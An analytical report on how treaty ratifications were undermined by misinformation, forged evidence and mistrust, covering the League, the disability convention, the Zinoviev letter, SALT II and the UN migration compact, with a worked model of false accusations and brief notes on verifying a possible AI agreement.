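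Opposition to the League was therefore mostly open. Borah spoke against the treaty for two hours on the day of the vote. No one seems to have threatened senators with anything worse than losing their seats. Lodge's weeks of reading aloud come closest to failing the procedure test, but the treaty reached the floor, and every senator had to vote on it by name. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* ranks the rejection fifth among the worst American foreign policy decisions, but a bad decision does not imply sabotage.

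### What home-schooling groups said about the disability convention

The disability convention is a harder case because some of its opponents made claims the text did not support. The convention bans discrimination against disabled people in areas such as education, work and health care. Parts of it appear to follow the Americans with Disabilities Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*. President Barack Obama signed it in 2009 and sent it to the Senate in May 2012.

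Much of the opposition came from parents who homeschooled their children. They feared Article 7, under which "the best interests of the child shall be a primary consideration" in all actions concerning disabled children. The floor debate in the Congressional Record's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2012) includes a letter, sent by the Home School Legal Defense Association, in which leaders of forty organisations argued that Article 7 would override parents' right to direct the education of a child with special needs. Senator Jim Inhofe of Oklahoma warned that "unaccountable bureaucrats" could forcibly move a disabled child from home to a government school, even if the Senate attached reservations.

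The convention gives no one that power. It sets up a committee of 18 experts who read reports from governments and reply with non-binding suggestions. Article 23 forbids taking children from their parents because of a disability.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2012) also proposed conditions that addressed the fear directly. One stated that "best interests of the child" had only its existing meaning in American law, and that Article 7 required no change to that law. Another stated that the UN committee had no authority to compel the United States to act. A third declared the convention "not self-executing", so nobody could enforce it in an American court unless Congress passed a separate law.

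The opponents' evidence came from countries without these conditions. Their letter cited a New Zealand law that lets an official send a child with special needs to a state school. The National Catholic Register's *Parents’ Rights Groups Lead Successful Fight to Stop U.N. Disabilities Treaty* reports that the Home School Legal Defense Association also pointed to Botswana, where a judge had ordered four religious families to send their children to public schools. But that judge relied on a different treaty, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

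Other claims were plainly wrong. Eagle Forum (2012), a conservative group, said the convention would have given the UN "unprecedented authority over American businesses". The convention gave the UN no authority over them, and a proposed reservation ruled out any new duty to regulate private conduct. Five Republicans on the Foreign Relations Committee wrote that the convention would have the same legal authority as the Constitution. A treaty ranks below the Constitution and has the same standing as a federal statute, as Jeff Sessions, another opponent of the convention, told the Senate.

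### Could a committee change what the words mean?

Senator Mike Lee of Utah made a better legal argument. He accepted that the convention would not directly undo any American statute, but he worried that its vague phrases would acquire their meaning later. A UN committee would interpret them, other countries would adopt its interpretation, and that interpretation might eventually become part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. American judges sometimes draw on such rules. Lee thought ratification would make all this easier.

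He had some evidence that UN committees stray from their subject. The women's rights committee had recommended that China decriminalise prostitution, and the racial discrimination committee had criticised American detention policy at Guantánamo Bay. The forty organisations also cited the case of a woman whom federal prosecutors had charged under a law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, for conduct that her state would once have handled. But Congress had passed that law separately, and the Foreign Relations Committee did not want a new law for the disability convention. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the chemical weapons law did not cover what the woman had done.

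John Kerry, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, replied that suggestions with no legal force had never threatened anyone. He cited a 2004 Supreme Court decision that noted that a similar declaration had kept another human rights treaty from creating obligations that federal courts could enforce. When he pressed Lee for an example of the harm, Lee admitted he could not prove where it would arise.

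Refusing to ratify also gives little protection against the process Lee described. A treaty's rules can bind a country that never joined it if they become customary law. In 2005 the Supreme Court cited the UN children's convention, which the United States has never ratified, when it abolished the death penalty for crimes committed by minors. So Lee was right that treaties can influence American judges, but they can do so without the Senate's consent. His argument was honest and had some merit, but it was a weak reason to reject this convention.

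Lee's side also asked why the country should ratify a treaty that changed nothing. Jon Kyl of Arizona argued that the convention either had real effects, which should worry Americans, or was pointless. Kerry answered that it would change other countries' laws rather than American ones, and that members could press those countries to improve. Kyl doubted this because China had ratified the convention and still allowed officials to confine people merely suspected of having a mental disability.

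Supporters made false statements too. Kerry told Inhofe that no change to the convention could affect the United States without the Senate's consent. But under an exception described in his own committee's report, amendments to four articles, most of them about the UN committee, bind every party once two-thirds have ratified them. The United States could block such an amendment, because the parties must first adopt it by consensus, but American diplomats, not the Senate, would make that decision. Kerry also said that President George W. Bush had signed the convention, but the Bush administration had announced that it would not sign because of concerns about sovereignty.

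### Five votes short

The Senate voted on the disability convention on 4 December 2012. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader disabled by a war wound, came to the chamber at the age of 89 to support it. The vote was 61 to 38 in favour, five short of the 66 needed with 99 senators present (Human Rights Watch, 2012). All 38 opponents were Republicans, according to *Ratification of Treaty on Rights of Persons With Disabilities Fails* (Shah, 2012), while eight Republicans voted yes. Johnny Isakson of Georgia voted against the convention after supporting it in committee in July.

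Tom Harkin, who had sponsored the Americans with Disabilities Act, accused the opponents of relying on a "fictitious rationale" (Office of Senator Tom Harkin, 2012). The charge is fair for the claims about removing children and controlling businesses, but it does not prove that anyone lied. The best evidence that any opponent knew the claims were false is that the Foreign Relations Committee, on which Inhofe and Lee both sat, had unanimously agreed to the condition about Article 7. Lee did not mention the condition in the debate, and Inhofe insisted that reservations would not help. But a senator can know about a safeguard and sincerely doubt that it will work, so the false claims count as misinformation rather than proven deception.

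The false claims certainly reached the public. Sessions said his office had received about 1,000 letters against the convention and about 40 in favour. The claims' effect on the result is less certain. According to PolitiFact, 36 Republican senators, enough to defeat the convention, had signed a letter by September refusing to vote for any treaty in the session between the November election and the new Congress. Kerry replied that the Senate had approved treaties in such sessions 19 times since the 1970s, which makes the objection look like an excuse. But if the signatories meant what they wrote, the convention had lost before the forty organisations sent their letter in November.

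The September letter sought a postponement, and Lee complained that the Senate had not examined the convention properly. Another opponent, Chuck Grassley, objected that senators had only two hours of debate and could not offer amendments. The convention's opponents had some reason to complain of too little time, whereas the treaty's opponents in 1919 had used time to weaken it. Both complaints pass the procedure test, and the Senate reached a decision.

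The Foreign Relations Committee approved the convention again in July 2014, by 12 votes to 6. The full Senate did not take it up, and the convention went back to the committee automatically when that Congress ended. More than 190 other parties have joined the convention, but the full Senate has voted on it only once, in December 2012.

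## The Zinoviev letter and the Soviet brigade in Cuba

The arguments over the League of Nations and the disability convention were mostly about what the text would do. Opponents can also raise doubts about whether the other party will keep the agreement. Two agreements with the Soviet Union faced such doubts before ratification. In Britain in 1924, the doubts came from a letter that was probably forged. In the United States in 1979, they came from a real Soviet army unit in Cuba, which had been there for 17 years.

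### A letter about ratification

Britain's first Labour government took office in January 1924 under Ramsay MacDonald, without a majority in the House of Commons. On 8 August it signed two treaties with the Soviet Union, which the University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter* describes as an attempt to settle old disputes and restart trade. The government also promised to ask Parliament to guarantee a loan to the Soviet state, according to Papers Past's *Parliament Adjourns*, a news report of the time. It promised that nothing in the treaties would take effect until the Commons approved them.

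After his government dropped the prosecution of a communist editor, MacDonald lost a confidence vote on 8 October and called an election for 29 October. On 9 October the London headquarters of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) received a translated letter from its station in Riga, Latvia. The letter was dated 15 September and bore the name of Grigori Zinoviev, head of the Comintern, Moscow's organisation for promoting revolution abroad.

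The letter opened with Parliament's coming decision on the treaty. According to Alistair Lexden (2024), a historian and Conservative peer, it told British communists to make their sympathisers in the Labour Party "strain every nerve" to get the treaties ratified, and to step up agitation in the armed forces. Anyone who believed the letter was genuine had reason to see support for the treaties as obedience to Moscow, and to expect Moscow to break the pledge about propaganda in article 16 of the main treaty.

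SIS passed the letter to the Foreign Office, the War Office and Scotland Yard, and wrote in an accompanying note that its authenticity was "undoubted". SIS had made no effort to authenticate the letter, according to The Independent's *Official: Zinoviev letter was forged*. Major Desmond Morton of SIS later vouched for it to the Foreign Office, but The Washington Times (2018) reports that no evidence has turned up that he ever spoke to the letter's claimed source.

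MacDonald, who was away from London, had warned that any protest to Moscow must be "well-founded". On 24 October the Foreign Office sent the Soviet embassy a protest in his name but without his signature. Two hours later it gave the press both the protest and the letter, according to The Spectator's *Did the notorious Zinoviev letter ever exist?* (2018). The Daily Mail, which sold nearly two million copies a day, already had the letter, and its editor had shared it with rival papers. On 25 October, four days before the vote, the Mail's headline was "Civil War Plot by Socialists' Masters". Readers got the impression that MacDonald had kept quiet about the letter for weeks and protested only because the newspapers were about to print it.

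### Forgers and leakers

Gill Bennett, then the Foreign Office's chief historian, investigated the letter in the late 1990s with access to the British archives and some Russian ones. Nobody has produced an original, and the surviving texts are copies of copies. She concluded that Zinoviev was unlikely to have written it, partly because Moscow wanted the loan and was trying not to stir up trouble. She suspected White Russians, exiled opponents of the Bolsheviks, who were angry about the treaties and had a circle of forgers and contacts in Western intelligence. Lexden quotes her as saying that one of them, Ivan Pokrovsky, "may well have" forged it, with the knowledge, if not the help, of British intelligence officials in Riga.

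The University of Warwick's page says that the letter was "later confirmed as a forgery", a stronger claim than Bennett's finding. Stylistic arguments don't settle whether the letter was forged. Christian Rakovsky, the Soviet representative in London, said that it used the wrong title for the Comintern and the wrong form of signature, but the British government replied that official Soviet publications used both. The text resembles letters that Zinoviev certainly sent, but a competent forger would have made sure that it did.

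It is even less clear how the letter reached the Mail. Bennett's official study, *A most extraordinary and mysterious business* (1999), found that the paper and Conservative Central Office, the party's headquarters, could each have obtained it through several channels. One suspect was J. D. Gregory, a Foreign Office official with debts from currency speculation, who may have sold a copy. Bennett thought it was easier to see a political motive for Morton and for Joseph Ball of MI5, the domestic security service, both of whom were close to the Conservative Party. Donald im Thurn, a former MI5 officer, recorded in his diary that he had told Central Office about the letter and that the party's treasurer had promised £10,000, but im Thurn never managed to supply a copy.

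If the letter was a forgery, whoever wrote it clearly failed the deception test. The people who passed it on are harder to judge because, according to The Spectator's summary of Bennett's view, some in London neither knew nor cared whether it was false. But whoever at SIS wrote that its authenticity was "undoubted" implied that it had been checked, when it had not. That was misleading even if the writer sincerely believed the letter was genuine. Bennett found no evidence of an organised conspiracy by SIS, MI5 or the Foreign Office, though she has since written that she cannot rule out that individual officials were involved.

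### The election and the treaties

Labour lost the election, and many of its supporters blamed the letter for decades. Bennett writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter* that the Conservatives, who had been divided over free trade the year before, had reunited and "were always going to win". Labour fell from 191 seats to 151 but gained about a million votes. The Liberals collapsed, losing 118 seats. They could afford to contest only 346 constituencies, according to the Journal of Liberal History's *The 1924 general election*, and had annoyed many of their voters by putting Labour into office. Lexden thinks the letter helped drive nervous Liberals to the Conservatives, which is plausible and would have enlarged a victory that was coming anyway.

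The letter probably had even less effect on the treaties, because they were already in serious trouble in Parliament before anyone in London had seen it. On 1 October the Liberals, whose votes kept Labour in office, announced a motion against the treaty, objecting mainly that taxpayers would be liable for the loan. Papers Past's *Early Election* reported on 3 October that *The Times* called it "now certain" that the Commons would reject the treaty if the loan guarantee stayed in. The Conservative leader, Stanley Baldwin, expected his party to vote with the Liberals. The pro-Labour *Daily Herald* counted 28 Liberals who had pledged to support the treaty. With Labour's 191 members, they would have made 219 votes to the Conservatives' 258, so the treaty would have failed even if every other Liberal had abstained.

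By the same arithmetic, the letter can have had only a limited effect on the treaty through the election. Even if the letter caused the loss of all 40 seats, Labour would have returned without it with 191 seats, which had been too few in October. MacDonald could perhaps have dropped the loan guarantee and negotiated again, but a defeat on this scale ended that possibility. Jones (2025), in *The Manchester Liberal MPs and the First Labour Government*, names the treaty and the abandoned prosecution as the reasons Liberal members withdrew their support. The treaty therefore played a larger part in the government's fall than the letter did in the treaty's failure.

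In November the new Conservative government told Rakovsky that it could not recommend the treaties to Parliament or submit them to the King for ratification. In a separate note, it insisted that the letter was authentic, according to Papers Past's *Turned Down*. The foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, added that he objected to a whole body of revolutionary propaganda, of which the letter was only "a fair specimen". If he meant that, he would have distrusted Moscow even without the letter. Neither treaty entered into force, but in December 1929, with Labour back in office, the two governments exchanged notes confirming one clause from them, the pledge about propaganda in article 16, as a treaty record from the British foreign ministry, the FCDO (1930), shows.

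The forger and the newspaper probably wanted different things. If Bennett is right about the White Russians, the forger was attacking an agreement with Moscow, while the Mail and Conservative Central Office were attacking the Labour Party and found the agreement useful for that purpose. An outside saboteur doesn't need to share the goals of the domestic politicians who spread the material.

### An old brigade announced as new

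SALT II was a treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later, according to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*.

In July, Senator Richard Stone of Florida accused the Soviets at the treaty hearings of bringing a combat brigade into Cuba. Two secretaries and the director of the CIA denied any increase in Soviet forces there, and Frank Church of Idaho, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, endorsed their denials, according to *As in '79, Treaty Foes Resort to Red Herrings*, published in the Los Angeles Times eight years later. Newspapers had mentioned a brigade by 21 July, according to the editors' notes to *Letter From Senator Richard Stone to President Carter*, but the story did not attract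 lasting attention.

Late in August a new intelligence report confirmed that the brigade existed. It leaked, and the administration began telling senior members of Congress. Church was facing a hard campaign for re-election and had just vouched for the denials. On the evening of 30 August he called a press conference in Boise and demanded the immediate withdrawal of all Soviet combat troops from Cuba. A week later, according to Opinion Archives' *Standoff in Cuba*, he said there was "no likelihood whatever" that the treaty would pass while the troops stayed.

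The brigade had 2,000 to 3,000 men and had been on the island since the missile crisis of 1962, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). American officials insisted at the time that it posed no offensive threat. SALT II did not cover troops in Cuba, so even a newly arrived brigade would not have broken it. The announcement still made the Soviets appear to be moving troops in secret while signing treaties. It also raised doubts about whether American intelligence agencies could verify the treaty, since they had only just noticed a brigade close to Florida and would have to count missiles in Siberia.

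The controversy over the brigade did little direct damage to the Senate timetable. Time's *The Storm over Cuba* reports that Church postponed the treaty hearings for a day to question the secretary of state and the CIA director about the brigade. The committee spent further time on Cuba that autumn, but finished examining the treaty in October. On 11 October Church proposed that the Senate approve SALT II only if the president affirmed that Soviet forces in Cuba were "not engaged in a combat role".

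That condition meant that routine training by an old unit could now be used as evidence against the Soviets. The brigade held another exercise in February 1980, and senior officials met at the White House to discuss it. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records a CIA official saying that such exercises took place about twice a year. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said that this one was much like the others. But Lloyd Cutler, the president's lawyer, warned that Church's condition was on the record, and that their biggest problem would be whether reporters saw a combat unit in a combat exercise.

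By the time of that meeting, the Senate had in practice stopped considering the treaty. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had "effectively killed any chance" of ratification, according to History.com's *Carter and Brezhnev sign the SALT II treaty*, and Carter gave up on it in January. Both countries still kept to the treaty's limits for years without ratifying it.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan mattered far more to the treaty's fate than the brigade in Cuba. It needed no exaggeration and was much better evidence of Soviet intentions than a brigade that had not moved. A press commentary from October 1979, in the CVCE history archive, judged that the brigade had "considerably reduced" the treaty's chances. The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America* describes a row that faded within weeks of a speech by Carter on 1 October, after years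 in which opinion had been hardening against Moscow. The treaty's approval was never assured. In an undated clipping held by the University of Idaho Library, Church gives it a 50-50 chance and cites a headcount in which supporters were 35 votes short of the 67 needed for approval and opponents were 17 short of the 34 needed to reject it.

The strongest argument that the brigade mattered is that the row over it delayed the SALT II treaty. Without the row, the Senate might have voted in the autumn of 1979, before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but it might also have rejected the treaty. It is hard to say more than that the row used up weeks when little time remained before the invasion.

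On the available evidence, the brigade affair was not sabotage. Stone was wrong to suggest that the brigade was new, but nothing shows that he or Church knew its history. Senator Henry Jackson, who declared the treaty "dead" unless the troops left, opposed it openly. Church had sponsored the treaty and seems to have been protecting himself. Still, deliberate sabotage could hardly have done the treaty more harm, and the underlying report of Soviet troops in Cuba was true.

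### Why suspicion is such an effective weapon

In peace talks, a third party can turn two negotiators against each other. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, used a mathematical model to examine why extremists sometimes wreck a peace process and sometimes fail. They argued that the violence is usually strategic and exploits mistrust between the moderates negotiating the deal.

Suppose a government has signed a peace agreement with the moderate leaders of a rebel movement. It doesn't know whether they mean to keep it or are using the pause to regroup. Extremists who want no agreement then set off a bomb. Sincere leaders would have tried to prevent the attack, while insincere ones would have let it happen, so an attack is more likely if the leaders are insincere. A government that reasons correctly will therefore trust the leaders less after the bomb, even if they had nothing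 to do with it. If its trust falls far enough, it will abandon an agreement that the moderates on both sides wanted.

One surprising result is that the attack does most harm when the moderates look strong. Weak leaders who fail to stop a bomb probably couldn't have stopped it, but strong leaders who fail look as if they chose not to. The Omagh bomb in Northern Ireland killed 29 people four months after the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, but the agreement survived. It probably helped that a splinter group had planted the bomb against the wishes of the main republican leaders.

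In his 1924 note, Chamberlain applied the same reasoning to the Comintern, arguing that it was so closely connected with the Soviet government that Moscow must answer for its letters. People could easily draw a similar inference about AI. If they think a government tightly controls its technology companies, they will treat one laboratory's violation as the government's decision, and an opponent who wants to discredit the government will only need a story about the laboratory.

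Kydd and Walter's extremists have to carry out a real attack. A forger needs only a convincing report of one.

### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. It is much simpler than Kydd and Walter's model.

A country gains 1 by ratifying an agreement if its partner complies and loses 3 if the partner cheats. Rejecting the agreement gives 0. If the partner complies with probability p, ratifying is worth p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than 0.75. Voters start out 85 per cent confident that the partner will comply, so they would ratify.

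Then a report appears that the partner is already cheating. Such a report appears in 80 per cent of cases where the partner is cheating and in 20 per cent of cases where it is honest. Out of 1,000 possible partners, 850 are honest and 150 are cheats. Reports appear about 170 of the honest partners and 120 of the cheats, so 59 per cent of the 290 accused partners are honest. That is below the voters' threshold of 75 per cent, so they reject the agreement, although the partner is still more likely to be honest than not.

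Now suppose that saboteurs produce so many false reports that 60 per cent of honest partners face one. If voters know this, they should take a report less seriously. Reports now name 510 honest partners and the same 120 cheats, so voters' trust in a reported partner falls only to 81 per cent and they still ratify. Once more than about 42 per cent of honest partners face false reports, a single report is no longer enough to make voters reject the agreement.

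Ignoring reports appears to defend against sabotage because it protects honest partners from false ones, but it also means that voters ignore reports that are true.

| Situation | Honest partners rejected | Cheats rejected | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few false reports; voters act on them | 20% | 80% | 0.59 |
| Many false reports; voters don't know it and act on them | 60% | 80% | 0.25 |
| Many false reports; voters know it and ignore them | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

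The gains are averages over all 1,000 partners, counting each rejection as 0. Voters who see through the campaign do better than voters who fall for it, but their average gain is about a third lower than when false reports were few, and they accept every cheat. A country that intends to cheat would therefore benefit from many false accusations against everyone, including itself.

Real voters don't update their beliefs this neatly, and many decide on party lines. The result also depends heavily on the initial level of trust. If close allies begin at 95 per cent, the first report would reduce trust only to 83 per cent and the agreement would still pass, while an agreement between rivals who begin at 70 per cent would fail even without sabotage. Agreements are most vulnerable when trust starts just high enough for them to pass, and any agreement between the United States and China is unlikely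 to start much higher than that.

### Weak verification

An AI agreement would be more vulnerable than SALT II if the parties could not check compliance well. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a data centre running a forbidden training run may look the same from outside as one doing permitted work. Without reliable checks, voters would have to rely on leaked documents, defectors and statements by intelligence agencies, and AI makes the documents easier to fake.

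A government accused of cheating would struggle to clear its name. Its denial would be almost no evidence of innocence, because honest and dishonest governments both deny cheating. Zinoviev's denial reached London the day after the Mail's story and changed little. Opening the laboratory would be more convincing, but it might give secrets to a rival. Inspectors whom both sides trust could help by making false reports easier to expose.

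Voters who had already heard several false alarms might not believe an intelligence agency's true warning unless the agency published how it knew. The treaty partner could then close off the source.

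## False claims about the UN migration compact and the WHO pandemic agreement

The Global Compact for Migration is a non-binding United Nations text from 2018 that sets out 23 objectives for governments, such as collecting better data on migration. Anyone could read it online, so its contents were not in doubt, unlike those of the Zinoviev letter. Far-right campaigners still told Europeans that it would force their countries to admit migrants, and eight EU governments voted against it or abstained. Opponents of the World Health Organization's (WHO) pandemic agreement similarly claimed that it would force countries to lock down, but a separate dispute over who gets vaccines is delaying that agreement.

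### What the migration compact said

Every UN member except the United States accepted the compact's text in July 2018. *Austria and the Global Compact on Migration* (Müller and Gebauer, 2021) points out that the compact reaffirms states' sovereign right to determine their own migration policy. It also lets them distinguish between regular and irregular migrants. A government could ignore all 23 of the compact's objectives without breaking any law.

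Campaigners misrepresented the UN migration compact. In Germany, the blogger Vera Lengsfeld wrote that the UN wanted to compel Western states to accept a massive relocation of migrants. Conrad (2021) collected this and many other examples in *Post-Truth Politics, Digital Media, and the Politicization of the Global Compact*. Swedish bloggers claimed that the compact did not separate legal from illegal migration, and inferred that migrants could settle wherever they liked. A Dutch member of the European Parliament, Marcel de Graaf, said that criticising the compact could become a crime. The Daily Express in Britain picked up his claim, according to *The Far Right targets the UN Migration Pact* (Murdoch, 2018), an article for the anti-racism group Hope not Hate.

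The Belgian politician Gerolf Annemans told a Euronews (2018) panel that the compact would "severely punish media that do not promote migration". This distorted Objective 17, which calls for governments to stop giving public money to media that systematically promote intolerance towards migrants, while fully respecting press freedom. A journalist could reasonably dislike that clause, but it does not punish media for failing to promote migration.

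People also had honest reasons to oppose the compact. One of its aims was to improve opportunities for legal migration, and a voter who wanted less migration could reasonably object to that.

### How the campaign reached the Austrian government

A few people on the far right had attacked the compact as early as July 2017, but sustained campaigning began in September 2018. Martin Sellner, the Austrian co-leader of the far-right youth movement Generation Identity, started a campaign with videos, a petition and online chat groups. Murdoch reports that he wanted to press right-wing populist parties "to live up to the expectations of their voters". His following was small, with about 7,700 members in the main chat channel, but 83,000 people eventually signed the petition.

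The most important party was Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ), the junior partner in the government. It had shown little interest in the compact during the negotiations, regarding it as a technical matter. Müller and Gebauer credit a social media campaign by right-wing activists with bringing it to the leadership's attention. On 10 September the party's leader, Vice-Chancellor Heinz-Christian Strache, said he was "absolutely critical" of the compact. Strache called it a "pact of the devil", and Müller and Gebauer counted 159 Facebook posts about it by leading FPÖ politicians between September and December, 98 of which presented it as a threat.

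The chancellor, Sebastian Kurz of the conservative People's Party, had to change his position more, because Austria had represented the EU in the negotiations and he had supported an active Austrian role when he was foreign minister. By mid-October his government objected to 17 of the 23 objectives, and on 31 October it withdrew. Wegschaider (2018) wrote the next day in *Communication Breakdown in Austria* that few people were surprised, after weeks of attacks by the FPÖ and other far-right groups.

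The strongest evidence of the campaign's influence is a set of translation errors in Austria's official statement on the compact. The statement referred to "planned migration" where the UN's German text had "regular migration", and to "criminal profiling" instead of "migrant profiling". The same errors had appeared prominently on websites campaigning against the compact, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Austria's foreign ministry, which had negotiated the text, had largely lost control of the decision, and Strache's office had reportedly sent the foreign minister's staff wording for the official position.

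Whether this was deception depends on what the speakers knew. Many people who shared the claims probably believed them. The FPÖ's ministers had less excuse, since they could have checked with the diplomats who had negotiated the text, but they may not have done so. Conrad describes the campaign's use of false information only as "presumably" strategic, which seems the right degree of confidence. Some of the campaigners were probably being deceptive, but the public evidence does not prove that any particular one was.

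### The evidence from tweets and newspapers

Much of what the public knows about the online campaign comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on extremism, whose analysis Politico reported in January 2019. Jakob Guhl of ISD described the data in *Too little too late*, an interview published by the German political foundation FES. ISD collected 267,865 tweets about the compact from Germany in the second half of 2018. Hardly anyone discussed the compact until mid-September, when far-right accounts took it up. Sellner's petition was the most shared link until the end of October.

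ISD also examined the 100 most watched YouTube videos on the compact. Far-right, populist and conspiracy channels made 75 of them, established German-language media nine, and Russian state media eight. These figures don't measure what viewers believed. The tweet sample may also overstate the far right's share, because ISD chose some of its search terms from networks it was already monitoring.

Conrad counted articles about the compact in 13 German, Austrian and Swedish newspapers and closely studied how 60 of those articles presented it. He also identified the Twitter users whose posts about the compact got the most likes and retweets.

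| Month in 2018 | Germany | Austria | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| August | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| September | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| October | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| November | 88 | 88 | 9 |
| December | 40 | 30 | 28 |

From this, Conrad reconstructed four steps. Newspapers first reported the July agreement as routine news, then lost interest while opponents organised online. Politicians began to respond to the online criticism, and finally the newspapers joined the argument, some exposing the false claims and others repeating them. He concluded that the compact became controversial "more or less purely" because right-wing actors could exploit social media.

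Guhl drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The number of tweets rose eightfold after Austria announced its withdrawal, and he took this to mean that political decisions shape online discussion rather than the reverse. Conrad's figures for Germany support Guhl, since German papers published five articles in October and 88 in the month after Austria withdrew.

Austria fits Conrad's account better, because the online campaign and the FPÖ's attacks came before the government's decision. The two conclusions are compatible if the activists only had to influence one party in one government. Once Austria had withdrawn, newspapers in neighbouring countries had to cover the story. Even in Austria, the campaign cannot have worked through volume at first, because Strache made his statement a few days before the number of German tweets began to rise. Either a small group of activists reached his party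 directly, or he recognised a useful issue early.

Conrad chose three countries because their debates were heated, so his study cannot show how often such campaigns fail. Some clearly failed. Generation Identity's Danish petition got fewer than 5,000 signatures, according to Murdoch, and the group's British branch generated little interest.

### Where the campaign changed policy

States adopted the compact at a conference in Marrakesh on 10 December 2018, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it on 19 December by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions. Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United States and Israel voted against it. Austria, Bulgaria, Italy, Latvia and Romania were among the countries that abstained.

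The online campaign cannot explain the decisions of all eight EU governments on that list. Hungary announced its withdrawal in July, about two months before Sellner began campaigning. In Poland, Generation Identity had very few members, and hostility to immigration was widespread before the campaign. Murdoch therefore warned against exaggerating the activists' role and saw them as exploiting existing concerns. They may still have had an indirect effect through Austria's decision, which World Politics Review's *Populists Keep Winning the Messaging War in Europe Over Migration* calls a turning point. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Poland all withdrew within three weeks of it.

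Rone and Fielitz (2023), in *‘Stop the Pact’!*, compared Austria, Belgium, Germany and Italy, which had different kinds of government and different histories of protest over migration. They separated the campaign's effect on whether a country supported the compact from its longer-term effect on immigration policy. The make-up of the government appears to have influenced the immediate decision more than the intensity of the campaign did.

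| Country | Far-right or nationalist party in government | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Freedom Party, as junior partner | Withdrew and abstained |
| Italy | League, as coalition partner | Abstained |
| Belgium | New Flemish Alliance, until it left | Supported the compact; the government fell |
| Germany | None | Supported the compact |

Germany had a large online campaign and as many newspaper articles in November as Austria, but its government kept supporting the migration compact. Guild (2019) calls Austria the easiest target because of its coalition, followed closely by Italy. Romania, which abstained under a left-leaning coalition, is an exception in her account.

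Austria provides the strongest evidence that the campaign changed policy. The FPÖ had been in government for most of the negotiations without objecting, and without the activists it might well have let the compact pass. The activists did have a receptive audience, since the party would have been open to any attack on a migration agreement and Austrians were already naming immigration as their country's biggest challenge in the spring of 2018. Public opinion is weaker evidence of the campaign's effect. In a November poll, 49 per cent of Austrians backed the government's refusal and 29 per cent disagreed, but the government had already made its decision, which may have influenced the answers.

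Sellner's influence is harder to judge in Italy, because the League had campaigned against immigration for years and already had its own reasons to be suspicious of a UN text on the subject.

In Belgium, the New Flemish Alliance (N-VA), the country's largest party, left the government on the weekend before the Marrakesh conference because the prime minister, Charles Michel, intended to support the compact. Michel went to Marrakesh anyway and resigned later that month. On one view, the compact was only a pretext, and the Bertelsmann Foundation writes that the N-VA "engineered" the collapse. The circumstances are consistent with this view, since the N-VA had belonged to the government that accepted the text in July, a federal election was due in May 2019, and the far-right Vlaams Belang was competing for the same voters. The N-VA had also run advertisements against the compact, with images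 apparently modelled on those of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a German far-right party, but withdrew them after widespread criticism.

None of this proves that the N-VA's objection was insincere. It is normal in a democracy for a party to change its position because its voters have noticed an issue, and leaving a coalition is a legitimate way to oppose its policy. Vlaams Belang would probably have pushed the N-VA to the right on migration that winter even without the compact. The campaign provided the occasion for that shift, but it did not stop Belgium from voting for the compact.

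### The supporters' silence

None of the 13 newspapers in Conrad's study published an article on the compact in August 2018, and they published only two in September. Guhl found no visible factual corrections or challenges to the compact's opponents in the German online discussion until November. For about six weeks, someone who heard a rumour about the compact and searched for it would have found mostly material from its opponents.

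Governments had reasons to say little about the migration compact, which was non-binding and mostly dull. Playing down an issue is also a recognised way of dealing with parties that benefit from it, and *The global compact for migration* examines such strategies in France, Belgium and the Netherlands.

The silence left false claims unanswered, and opponents also presented it as evidence of a plot. Swedish bloggers said that politicians meant to adopt the compact before the public noticed. The centre-right Moderates, who had no part in the original campaign, then asked why the government had not analysed the consequences or brought the matter before parliament. Many voters who would have dismissed the idea of a plot could share that concern. In Germany, conservatives in Angela Merkel's party demanded a debate on similar grounds.

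This complaint was fair, regardless of who made it first. The Swedish parliament dealt with the compact only in a committee hearing on 29 November, less than two weeks before the Marrakesh conference. Austria's parliament debated it three weeks after the government had withdrawn. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a liberal German newspaper, concluded that the German government had "failed" to build support for the text.

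It is less certain that speaking up earlier would have worked. A government that publicizes an obscure document may draw attention to it before its opponents do. No country in these studies tried a prominent early campaign, so there is nothing to compare the silence with. Guhl argues that corrections achieve little once people have heard a false claim for months, which suggests that waiting until November was a mistake, even if July would have been too soon.

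### The claim that an agreement takes away sovereignty

According to Rone and Fielitz, the 17 countries that abstained or voted against the compact feared interference in their national sovereignty. Opponents of the disability convention made much the same claim in 2012. The claim is hard to answer because people mean different things by it, some of which are true.

The claim that the UN migration compact would let the UN overrule a national parliament on immigration was false. The compact created no such power and no court to enforce its objectives.

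Kurz argued more carefully that by staying out, Austria would help prevent the compact from becoming customary international law. Senator Mike Lee had raised a similar worry about the disability convention. Widespread approval of a text can help show that states regard its rules as law, but the compact was explicitly non-binding, which suggests that the states approving it did not think they were accepting a legal duty. A government that was still worried could have supported the compact and stated in writing that it accepted no new obligation.

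Kurz also complained that the text did not separate migration from asylum. The objection was weak because UN members were negotiating a separate compact on refugees at the same time.

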